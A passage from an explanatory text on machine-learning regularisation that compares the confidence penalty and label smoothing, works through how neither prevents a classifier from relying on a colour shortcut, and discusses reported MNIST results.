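| 2 | 0.7 | 0.68 |

The same condition holds for ten classes if the nine wrong ones are equally likely and $z$ is the gap between the correct logit and the others. At $\beta = 1$, the value that worked best on MNIST, the correct class gets a probability of only 0.48. The prediction is still right because each wrong class gets about 0.06.

*Label smoothing* has a similar effect. It replaces the true label with a mixture of that label and a uniform distribution $u$ over the classes. With two classes and 10% smoothing, the target probability is 0.95, so the logit stops growing at 2.9. Pereyra and colleagues relate the two methods through the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another and depends on the order in which they are compared. Label smoothing adds $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(u\,\|\,p)$ to the loss, and the confidence penalty adds $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,u)$,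 up to constants.

Both methods limit the logit but do not determine which feature produces it. If colour matches the label in every training picture, and colour and shape are again ±1, the loss at $\beta = 0.5$ is lowest whenever the two weights add up to 2.2. As with margin control, this total can be split between the two features in any way.

The mixture then depends on how fast each feature's contribution grows under gradient descent. With the class averages from the first table and no noise, colour keeps its early lead of about 2.6 to 1 at every step, with or without the penalty. At a logit of 2.2, colour contributes 1.6 and shape 0.6, so a green 3 gets a logit of about −1 and the model classifies it as a 7 with 73% confidence. An unpenalised model that has reached a logit of 10 makes the same mistake with 99% confidence, so the penalty makes the error less confident but doesn't correct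 it.

The penalty could do more when some training pictures have the wrong colour. For logits near zero, $-\beta H$ equals a constant plus about $\beta z^2/8$, so it resembles the squared penalty that Puli and colleagues use for margin control. At $\beta = 1$, the penalised loss has its minimum at the same logit as their damped loss with $T = 1$. For large logits, however, the entropy is close to zero and hardly changes, so the penalty would be slow to correct a network that is already very confident.

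Pereyra and colleagues did not test this. Their six benchmarks cover image classification, language modelling, translation and speech recognition, and none was designed to contain a shortcut. On MNIST, the penalty gave an error of 1.17%, against 1.23% for label smoothing and 1.28% for *dropout*, which switches off random units during training. The test digits are grey and come from the same source as the training digits, so the improvement doesn't show how accurate the network would be if a colour stopped matching the label.
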